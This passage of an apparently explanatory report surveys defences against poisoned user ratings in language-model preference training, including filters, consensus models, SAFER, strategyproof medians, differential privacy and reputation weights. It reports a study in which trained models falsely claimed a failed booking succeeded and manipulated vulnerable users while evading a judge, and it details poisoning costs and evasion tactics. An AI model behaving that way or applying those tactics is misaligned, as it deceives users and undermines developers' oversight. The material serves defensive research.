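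The researchers would then repeat the training without the attackers' ratings and have honest users who took no part in the training compare the resulting models. Part of any loss in quality will come from having fewer ratings, so if the rule against dictated answers removes 20% of honest feedback, the filtered model should be compared with one trained on a random 80% of that feedback. If the filtered model is worse at translation, or at accepting corrections, the rule has removed feedback that the remaining ratings can't replace. The researchers should report these losses by language and type of task, since a small average loss could hide a large one for people who mostly use the assistant to translate.

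## Finding poisoned ratings before training

Some poisoned ratings will get past the controls at collection, so a company can also search its stored records before training on them. A filter gives each record a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Because poisoned ratings are rare, most of the ratings flagged by even an accurate filter are honest. The filters that researchers have tried on poisoned feedback for language models were much less accurate.

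### Mostly false alarms

Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 ratings contains 200 poisoned ones. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 9,998 |
| Kept | 20 | 989,802 |

Under 2% of the flagged ratings are poisoned. To raise that share to half, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.018% of honest ratings, less than a fiftieth of its current rate.

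If the company drops every flagged rating, it loses only 1% of its honest feedback. Reviewing the 10,178 flagged ratings at two minutes each would take about 340 hours. A company that trains every few months could manage that, but one with a five-hour cycle like Cursor's would need 68 people working without a break. Reviewers may not be able to identify the poison anyway. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that manual screening is unreliable, because a strange label may just express an unusual preference.

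If filtering removes 90% of an attacker's 200 poisoned ratings, the remaining 20 may be too few to change the model. But an attacker who expects this loss can submit 2,000 ratings so that 200 remain. At five ratings per account, that takes 400 accounts, which would cost $104 at the average US price of a phone verification.

False alarms may also be spread unevenly across raters. Suppose 2% of the honest ratings come from specialists who often reject the popular answer, and the filter flags a fifth of those ratings but only 0.6% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 1%, so it would not reveal that the company had lost 4,000 of its most informative ratings. Methods that reward agreement carry the same risk. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and prioritises labels with high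 consensus. It could give a low reliability estimate to a specialist who is right when most raters are wrong.

### What filters look at

| Filter | Input | Score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | Prompt, answers and label | How strongly a reward model or judge disagrees with the label | The model doesn't know the truth, or has biases of its own |
| Loss or gradient | Records and a model trained on them | How badly the model fits the label, or how unusual the resulting update is | Poison that dominates its topic fits well |
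| Consensus | Models trained on separate parts of the data | How many models disagree with the label | The other parts contain nothing on the topic |
| Internal features | Activations inside a reward model | How far the label favours answers with unwanted features | No feature corresponds to the attacker's target |
| Clusters | Many records, with accounts and times | How unlikely the pattern is among independent users | The attacker spreads the ratings out |

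Every filter has to find poisoned ratings among labels that already conflict. Yang and colleagues list three sources of this conflict: difficult comparisons, a shortage of experts, and systematic differences between annotators.

### Asking another model

A reward model trained on trusted data can rescore both answers in a record, and the filter flags the record if the rejected answer scores higher. A general language model acting as a judge can make the same comparison. Either method might catch a label that favours a dangerous answer over a safe one, but neither can detect a false claim about a small company without the relevant facts.

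Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each cleaned version of four public datasets, then used a separate reward model to score the trained models' answers. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
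|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Of the 13 methods, only removal by majority vote did better than no cleaning on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, ten did worse. Reversing suspicious labels usually did more harm than removing them, partly because some of those labels were correct.

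On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the records that all six models reject nearly halved the score, while removing every record that most of them reject raised it considerably. This is hard to explain, because the first set is a subset of the second, so removing only that set should be the more cautious choice. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

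Yeh and Li added no poisoned records, and they note that without known correct labels they could not measure how many bad records each method caught or how many good ones it discarded. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 records that the majority vote had flagged, and many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Removing such records improves a dataset, but it is weak evidence that the method would catch poison, because an attacker's prompt is usually specific.

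### Labels that fit badly

A loss filter doesn't need a trusted model. The company trains a reward model on all its ratings, then looks for labels where the model still scores the rejected answer above the preferred one. Under Bradley-Terry, the loss of a label is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.05 if the preferred answer scores three points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

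Filtering out labels with high loss under a fitted model can find scattered errors, because the model learns what raters normally prefer from the correct labels around them. On an obscure topic, where false labels can outnumber honest ones, the filter can discard the honest labels and keep the false ones. For example, if a pair of answers has 100 false labels and 10 honest ones, the fitted model gives the false answer a 91% chance of being preferred. Each false label then has a loss of 0.10, compared with 2.40 for each honest one.

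Gradient filters examine how each record would change the model's weights. DPO scales each record's gradient by a factor that reveals little at the start of training, when it is the same for every label. The direction of the change is more informative, because 200 ratings that promote one claim all push the weights in a similar direction. However, 200 honest ratings of a popular recipe also do this, so a shared direction alone doesn't show that ratings are poisoned.

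Wu and colleagues tested filters on a safety dataset after reversing 0.3% of its labels to make a reward model built on LLaMA-7B favour or reject particular answers. One defence trained the reward model, removed the records with the highest loss, and trained it again. The team set it to remove 1.5 times as many records as they had poisoned, though a real defender wouldn't know how many were poisoned. Another defence turned the text of each pair into a list of numbers and removed the outliers. Neither had a significant effect on the best attacks, which still succeeded nearly every time.

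Wu and colleagues give the many identical answers in the dataset as a main reason why the attack was so effective. The repetition may also have made the false labels consistent with one another, so that few had an unusual loss. Their attacker could choose among all the labels in the dataset but did not try to evade the filters, so the defences failed even without an adaptive attack. The three detectors that Sun and colleagues tried on feedback for code assistants also failed, against a different kind of attack.

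### Models trained on separate data

A model trained on poisoned labels can fail to detect them, so a consensus filter trains several models on separate parts of the data and checks each label against models that were not trained on it. COBRA, which Haider and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, uses a consensus-based reward to counter malicious feedback. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) group COBRA with cleaning methods that rely on heuristics or on groups of models, and warn that such methods may overlook unusual but valuable annotations.

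How the company divides the data matters. A random split into ten parts puts about 20 of 200 poisoned ratings in each, so every model learns a little of the false claim. If the company keeps each account's ratings together, an attacker with one account can influence only one model, and the other nine can outvote it. An attacker with fake accounts spread across the parts would remove much of this protection. If nobody else has rated the topic, the other nine models also have little basis for judging the claim.

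*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes a method in which two reward models screen each other's training data. With 40% label noise, the method improved results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. This is good evidence that consensus helps when errors are common, but it doesn't show what would happen if a few hundred false labels were consistent with one another on a topic with no honest ratings.

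### Features inside the reward model

Shi and colleagues' method, SAFER, finds preference pairs that teach a reward model unsafe habits. A reward model's activations are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly, so SAFER uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. SAFER finds the pairs using these features, many of which have a recognisable theme, such as data privacy or insults.

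They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature $i$, they added up its activations over all preferred answers, giving $h_i^+$, and over all rejected answers, giving $h_i^-$, then calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

$C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with $h_i^+ = 1.5C$ and $h_i^- = 0.5C$ scores 0.33. GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest positive and negative scores for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

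To score an answer, SAFER adds the activations of features typical of preferred answers, subtracts those of features typical of rejected ones, and divides by the answer's length. A pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A low pair score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer. The next table shows the RewardBench safety scores of new reward models trained with 4% of the pairs removed.

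| Pairs removed | 1-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| Lowest reward gap | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| Lowest SAFER score | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The smaller model scored 92.57 when GPT-4o-mini chose the pairs. The gains from SAFER are small, and 4% was the best of the five removal rates tested. Random removal alone shifted the smaller model's score by up to 1.1 points. Still, SAFER beat random removal and the reward gap at all five rates on both models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

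Shi and colleagues ran this test on the original datasets, with no planted poison. In a separate experiment, they used SAFER's scores to attack the data, as an attacker with access to the tool could. Reversing 5% of the labels cut the smaller model's safety score to 71.76 without lowering its score for ordinary chat. An obvious next test is whether the filter can find those reversed labels, especially when the reward model whose features it uses has also been trained on them.

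SAFER's 32 features all concern safety, so they would probably miss a polite, false claim about a company's accounts. They can also give sensible labels low scores. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. The pair gets a score of −1.39, so a strict threshold would remove it even though the rater understood the question.

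### Patterns across accounts and time

A developer can detect coordinated ratings only by comparing them with one another. If 20 accounts approve the same claim about an obscure company in one week, each rating looks normal by itself, so a filter that checks ratings one at a time will miss the pattern.

If answers about this company normally attract two ratings a week from independent users, the chance of 20 or more in one week is less than one in a trillion. A news story could also prompt a burst of honest ratings, so the filter has to check for other signs of coordination. If users normally approve of 70% of these answers, the chance that 20 independent users would all approve is less than one in a thousand. Accounts opened on the same day, or prompts with nearly the same wording, would make coordination even more likely.

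Clustering also makes review more manageable. If the company sorts its million ratings into 50,000 groups and wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers have 500 groups to read, which takes 83 hours at ten minutes each instead of 340. Most flagged groups will still be legitimate, but a reviewer who sees 20 near-copies from new accounts has far more evidence than one who sees a single thumbs-up.

An adaptive attacker can reword the claim, use older accounts and slow down. Adding two ratings a week to the topic's usual two would attract little attention, but submitting 200 poisoned ratings would then take nearly two years. Splitting the campaign across several related topics would shorten it. Honest groups may also look coordinated. Members of a patients' forum might all try the same question after someone posts a bad answer, and speakers of a small language may share interests and phrasing. None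 of the studies discussed here tested this kind of filter on feedback for training language models, so its error rates are unknown.

### When training works around the filter

A company might want to screen out ratings that reward harmful behaviour, as well as poisoned labels. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users approved when a chatbot therapist encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

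The team then used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low threshold, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In a booking task, a software error prevented the assistant from buying a ticket. Without a filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. The judge often missed this subtler manipulation. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that passed. An attacker might be able to do the same by rewarding answers that slightly favour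 a claim without stating it.

These results came from simulated users and small models from 2024, and a stronger judge would probably catch more of the steering. It might still miss borderline cases, where each record looks acceptable and the harm comes from what the model generalises from all of them. *Alignment Tampering*, published in 2026, describes a related problem with sincere ratings. If a model's biased answers are also its best-written ones, raters will prefer them for their quality, and training can amplify the bias. A filter for false labels would not detect this, because the ratings are sincere.

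### What a fair benchmark needs

Researchers building a benchmark have to plant the poison themselves so that they know which records a filter should catch. Hilel and colleagues point out that earlier work on manipulating models generally assumed privileged access to the training process. In a benchmark for user feedback, attackers should have only a prompt box, rating buttons and a fixed budget for accounts. The dataset should include account histories and timestamps, because researchers can't test cluster filters without them. Poison should be as rare as a company would expect, because a filter that looks precise when 5% of the data is poisoned may be useless at 0.02%.

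A test of a filter should not give it information that a real defender would lack. Wu and colleagues based the number of records to remove on the true number of poisoned labels. For methods that needed a removal rate, Yeh and Li reported the best result of the four rates they tried. In a fair test, the defenders would fix their thresholds before seeing the attack.

The attackers should then get the filter and time to work around it. Mixing in some normal votes defeated most detection of one strategy on Arena, and a filter for training data could fail in the same way. The benchmark should report how much poison each filter misses before and after the attackers adapt. It should also report how often the trained model repeats the planted claims, because even if a filter removes 90% of the poison, the remaining 10% could be enough to plant them.

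The benchmark should also report false alarms separately for honest groups that a filter might mistake for attackers, such as speakers of less common languages, specialists who reject a popular error, and communities that discover the same bad answer together. Each group needs enough ratings for a meaningful result. If the benchmark contains 300 honest ratings in Welsh and a filter flags none, its true false-alarm rate for Welsh could still be as high as 1%. Members of each group should then compare models trained with and without the filter, because losing a few ratings may matter much more in a language that has only a few hundred than in English.

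## Limiting the influence of each rater

A company can limit how far any one account changes the model, whatever the account submits. Unlike filtering out poisoned feedback, this does not require the company to work out which ratings are false, so it can stop attacks that no filter recognises. However, the company has to keep track of which account gave each rating until training ends, and it needs some assurance that different accounts belong to different people.

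### Means and medians

Suppose ten raters score an answer. Nine report 0.5 and one reports 10. The mean is 1.45, almost three times what the other nine reported, while the median is 0.5. If the tenth rater reports 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 100.45 and the median is still 0.5.

The median loses this advantage when fake accounts outnumber honest raters. In the table, every honest rater reports 0.5 and every fake account reports 10.

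| Honest raters on the topic | Fake accounts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 4.97 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

If ten fake accounts and nine honest users rate the same topic, the median is further from honest opinion than the mean. Honest users who haven't rated the topic don't affect either figure, so a service with millions of users has little protection on an obscure topic that only nine of them have rated. Ten phone-verified accounts may cost an attacker only a few dollars.

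A smaller number of fake accounts can still shift the median, because honest raters rarely agree exactly. If ten fake accounts give the highest possible score alongside 20 honest raters, the median moves from the middle of the honest scores, ranked from lowest to highest, to about three quarters of the way up. The attacker still cannot move it outside the range of honest scores.

### When lying pays

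A limit on influence works better if raters also have no reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed when that is the case. In their model, each of $k$ raters labels a fixed set of $n$ comparisons. Rater $i$ values an answer by adding up its features with personal weights $\theta_i^*$, and can label as if they had other weights, $\tilde\theta_i$. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by doing this, whatever the others submit:

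$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^*, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $J_i$ is the rater's true satisfaction with the trained policy $\hat\pi$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ contains the rater's honest labels, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ contains the rater's dishonest labels, and $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ contains everyone else's labels.

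A small example from the paper, with feature names added here, shows how common methods fail this test. Answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The company picks the answer with the higher total satisfaction.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction of the rater who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
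| True satisfaction of the rater who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reported total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reported total if the rater who wants detail claims to hate warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The rater who wants detail gets answer B by pretending to dislike warmth. The same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to make the least satisfied rater as happy as possible. A rater who pretends to be miserable with answer A becomes the one the model is trained to please.

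The paper's worst case, in which one rater ruins the policy for a whole group, depends on the honest raters having mild preferences. With 11 raters, the ten honest ones each have a preference only a tenth as strong as the maximum the method accepts, so one rater who claims the maximum can narrowly outweigh all ten. A lower maximum would weaken this attack but also understate preferences that really are strong.

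### What strategyproofness costs

A strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best average satisfaction. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule for a single prompt, with the possible answers as candidates and the raters as voters. Each rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost zero.

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that always makes honesty each rater's best strategy must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose one of ten raters puts A first and B second, while the other nine put B first and A last. A rule that follows the first rater picks A, for a total satisfaction of about 1 out of a possible 10, when B would have given almost 10. A rule restricted to two answers does badly whenever everyone dislikes both. Choosing at random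 among such rules doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, and neither does collecting more labels.

This is a worst case, so a strategyproof method could do much better on typical preferences. But with thousands of raters the guarantee is nearly worthless, and a company that wants a useful one has to make assumptions about its raters or its model.

### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The algorithm works in four steps:

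1. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's labels.
2. Around each fitted model, it marks out the range of weights that the labels cannot rule out.
3. It picks one set of weights from each rater's range and takes the median for each feature, and it considers every possible way of picking.
4. It chooses the policy whose result is best under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 1, 0.2 and −0.5. The median is 0.2, so the model should be warm. If the rater at 1 claimed 10, or the rater at −0.5 claimed −10, the median would still be 0.2, so neither gains anything by exaggerating.

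This argument requires a model that can adjust each feature of its answers independently, so that only the sign of each median matters. The example with answers A and B violates this assumption because the model can add detail only by giving up warmth, and this trade-off is what allowed raters to gain by lying. Language models face similar trade-offs, such as between completeness and brevity, so the assumption excludes many of the cases in which raters would want to lie.

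Even with this assumption, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because an error in a fitted model can flip the sign of a median. The gain from lying is at most proportional to $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic term, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small when the rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Quadrupling $n$ halves the limit on the gain.

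The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, again leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage. Going from 10 raters to 100 multiplies the second term by ten unless each rater supplies 100 times as many comparisons. The algorithm therefore suits a small panel of annotators who each label thousands of pairs, but is a poor fit for millions of users who each click a few times.

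The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ comes from a lemma in which the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. This is true when opinions are symmetric around the average, but not in general. Suppose 30% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 70% mildly dislike it, at −0.1. The average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes a feature that would raise average satisfaction, no matter how many raters there are. The paper is purely theoretical, so it has no evidence on how often this would happen with real preferences.

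### Saboteurs

Strategyproofness gives raters a reason to report their true preferences, but it doesn't protect against raters whose true preferences are harmful. For example, a rater who wants the model to praise a particular company can attack the model by reporting that preference honestly.

The median still helps against a lone saboteur because it limits the effect of any single report, whatever the motive. But the definition of strategyproofness only covers one rater changing their labels while everyone else's stay the same. A person with 20 accounts can change 20 sets of labels at once, which may move the median even when no single set could. The theory also assumes that each rater labels a fixed set of comparisons, which fits annotators but not ordinary users.

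### Reward learning as a Borda count

Standard reward learning already combines conflicting opinions by a kind of voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, survey research that treats training objectives as voting rules. They report a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on labels from people with different preferences, implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, which is based on each answer's average position in the raters' rankings. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this gives the same order as ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win.

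Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B can change the result by falsely ranking A last.

| Share of comparisons won | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two raters put A last | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now wins, although no rater has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The lie works because comparisons with C, an answer nobody likes, count towards A's score. An and Du note that contributors who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply. Users who write their own prompts have some control over this.

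Under Copeland's rule, the company would instead count how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. A would then win both times, since three of the five raters still prefer it to B and to C. The related Kemeny rule selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the raters' comparisons. An and Du recommend smooth versions of both rules, which they developed with a colleague, because gradient-based training can use them as loss functions.

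These rules make some lies less effective, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies to them, and fake accounts can form a majority on an obscure topic as easily as they can control a median. The survey also suggests modelling groups of raters separately, so that attackers can't exploit the average of everyone's preferences. Companies often lack the information about raters that this requires, and An and Du warn that an attacker could target the model of one group. They list resistance to strategic steering as an open problem.

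### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Researchers developed differential privacy to prevent outsiders from learning about individuals from the results of a computation. It does this by making the result almost independent of any one person's data, which also limits what one person can do to the result. A training method $M$ has user-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data, and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

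$$\Pr[M(D')\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in O] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from randomness that the company adds to training, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) extends the bound to several poisoned records by changing them one at a time. The same argument works for accounts. Each changed account multiplies the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so $k$ accounts multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 30 accounts can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^3$, or about 20. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the allowance for failure adds less than 0.2 percentage points to this limit.

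The outcome could be a model that repeats a certain false claim in more than 1% of its answers. If training on clean data produced such a model one time in 1,000, 30 fake accounts could raise the chance to at most about 2%. With 70 accounts, the bound allows the chance to grow by a factor of about 1,100, so it no longer rules anything out. With fewer accounts, the guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows exactly how the training works, because it covers every possible dataset.

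*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies this reasoning to models that users' devices train together. When such a model favours one prediction strongly enough, the bound guarantees that a given number of malicious users cannot change that prediction.

A company can obtain the guarantee by averaging the gradients from each user's records, shortening any average that exceeds a fixed length, and adding random noise to the combined update. In any one step, a user with 1,000 ratings then has no more influence than a user with one. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) evaluates this method, User-wise DP-SGD, for fine-tuning on ordinary text. The method needs separate tests for preference training, because a label carries much less information than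 a page of text and the noise may obscure it.

### The loss in quality

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They first considered an older method that protects labels by flipping some of them at random. For a user with 50 labels and a total $\varepsilon$ of 3, this method would keep each label with a probability of only 51.5%, barely better than a coin toss.

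AUP-RLHF averages each user's gradients while training the reward model. It removes users whose average lies far from most others in the batch, then adds noise. Because the remaining users are similar, less noise is usually enough to hide any one user's contribution.

In the main test, 1,800 users each contributed 50 labels on summaries of Reddit posts. The team used the resulting reward model to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. GPT-4 then compared Gemma's summaries from before and after preference training.

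| $\varepsilon$ | Comparisons won against the starting model | Factor allowed to one account | Factor allowed to two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 20 | 403 |
| 8 | 63% | 2,981 | about 8.9 million |

At $\varepsilon = 3$, preference training made the summaries worse than no preference training. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it improved them, but the guarantee still allowed one account to turn an outcome with a probability of 1 in 3,000 into a near certainty. The team plotted the result of training without privacy but didn't give the number, so the win rates measure the change from the starting model but not the full loss in quality from adding privacy.

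A company with more users might do much better. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the error due to privacy is proportional to $1/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is now the number of users. To lower $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 0.1 without increasing this error, a company would need 80 times as many users, or 144,000, with 50 labels each. A popular chat product has far more users, though most of them rate much less often. The theory assumes a simple linear reward model, so this estimate still needs to be tested by experiment.

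Two features of AUP-RLHF limit its value against poisoning. It protects only labels and treats the prompts and answers as public, so its guarantee covers an annotator who mislabels assigned pairs but not a user who invents the prompts. It also removes honest users whose views are in the minority. If 47 of the 50 users in a batch have similar gradients and the other three differ sharply, it drops those three. When users disagree more widely, it stops training.

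Two other private methods protect only one record at a time. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the prompt and answers as well as the label. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO and leaves user-level protection to future work. If each record has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, an account with 50 ratings can change a probability by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Defending against an ordinary user's attack requires a method that protects everything in all of one user's records, and that method needs to be tested on deliberately poisoned feedback.

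### Reputation

A company could give more weight to feedback from accounts with a good record. Sun and colleagues suggested this for code assistants but did not test it. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) analyses raters who give feedback over many rounds. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, its method identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts each rater's weight to encourage honesty.

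Hao and Duan also found that a median can reward lying in their setting. Each of their raters wants the system to adopt their own report, but an honest rater with an unusual opinion never supplies the median. Raters therefore drift towards a common value, and the aggregate can stay wrong round after round even if one of them knows the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about medians, partly because their raters care about the final policy and not about whose report the system adopts.

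Reputation weights are vulnerable to raters who behave well first and attack later. Suppose an account's weight is $(c+1)/(t+2)$, where $t$ is the number of its ratings that the company has checked and $c$ is the number that were correct. A new account starts at 0.5. After 98 checked ratings, all correct, its weight is 0.99, and the owner can promote a false claim with almost twice the influence of a newcomer. Even if the company catches the first ten false ratings, the weight falls only to 0.90.

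Harsher penalties also affect honest raters. If each detected error halves an account's weight, three errors cut it to an eighth, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time will make three errors in 30 checks on average. On an obscure topic, the company may have no correct answer to check against, in which case false ratings don't reduce the attacker's weight.

A reputation system still slows attacks. An attacker rating once a minute would need about 33 hours to give 20 accounts a record of 98 correct ratings each, and the company would get 1,960 useful ratings. The company could also cap the weight of established accounts, which would reduce what an attacker gains by building a long record. Or it could require a separate record for each subject, so that someone could not use trust earned on recipes to give their ratings on medicines more weight. But separate records would also shut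 out a specialist who joins to correct a single mistake.

### Letting a small group correct an error

Suppose ten pharmacists notice that the model gives a wrong dose for a rare drug and rate its answers accordingly, while ten fake accounts promote a false claim about another rare drug. A rule that considers only how many accounts gave which ratings must give both groups the same influence. With user-level differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten accounts can multiply the average frequency of an answer by at most about 2.7. If the model would otherwise give the correct dose in 1% of its answers, the pharmacists could raise this to at most about 2.7%.

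Counting silent users as satisfied with the current answer would stop a few fake accounts from dominating an obscure topic, but it would also stop the pharmacists. A company needs information beyond the ratings to tell the two groups apart. It could verify professional qualifications, but that would require collecting more personal data and would exclude knowledgeable amateurs. It could also let a small group's ratings trigger a check against reliable sources, so that a correction depends on the evidence rather than the number of accounts. However, attackers could try to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms, and many subjects have no agreed source.

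Nobody has yet shown that a limit on each rater's influence can stop attackers who use fake accounts and still let a small group of specialists correct a model's errors. Researchers could test this by asking small groups of specialists to correct real errors while attackers with the same number of accounts try to plant false claims on equally obscure topics. For each method, they would count the corrections and false claims that reach the trained model. Tightening a limit will probably reduce both, so researchers should look for a method that blocks the false claims but lets most of the corrections through.

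## Training methods that tolerate false labels

A company can also change the training method so that false labels in the training set do less damage. It does not need to identify the false labels or keep a record of which account gave which rating. Methods designed for random errors can undo most of the damage those errors cause, but they can backfire when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Methods designed for that case have so far helped only against some attacks.

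### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose that chance reverses each label independently, with the same known probability $f$ below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) corrected the DPO loss for errors of this kind. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss for a pair with margin $m$, which grows as the policy shifts towards the answer marked as preferred. Reversing a label changes the sign of its margin. The company sees only the recorded label, so it needs a corrected loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over the random errors equals the loss on the true label, whichever answer that label favours:

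$$(1-f)\,\hat\ell(m) + f\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$

$$(1-f)\,\hat\ell(-m) + f\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the upper equation by $1-f$ and the lower one by $f$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat\ell(-m)$:

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(m) - f\,\ell(-m)}{1-2f} = \ell(m) - \frac{f}{1-2f}\,m$$

The last step uses the identity $\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=m$. The extra term makes every label push harder on the margin. At $m=0$, a label pushes with strength 0.5 under plain DPO. With $f=0.3$, the correction adds 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, for a total of 1.25. If seven labels in ten are true, the average push is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.5, the same as under plain DPO when all labels are true.

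This cancellation works only if false labels are equally common everywhere, but an attacker concentrates them on a target. The table shows the average push at $m=0$ on a single topic. A negative number means training moves towards the false answer.

| False labels on the topic | Plain DPO | Corrected for 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.25 |
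| 100% | −0.50 | −1.25 |

Where most labels are false, the correction makes the push in the wrong direction two and a half times as strong. Setting $f$ to the true share of false labels in the whole dataset doesn't help. With 200 false labels in a million, $f$ is 0.0002 and the correction almost vanishes, even if all 200 concern a topic that nobody else has rated.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested the corrected loss against random and deliberate label flips. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, it removed about three quarters of the change this caused in the policy. But when an attacker chose the same number of flips to steer training towards a particular policy, the corrected loss left the model almost four times as far as plain DPO did from the model trained on unflipped labels.

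### Preparing for the worst nearby dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a chosen distance of the recorded one, and does not require a known error rate. If the true preferences lie within that distance, the loss on them cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimised. The methods differ in which parts of the data they allow to vary.

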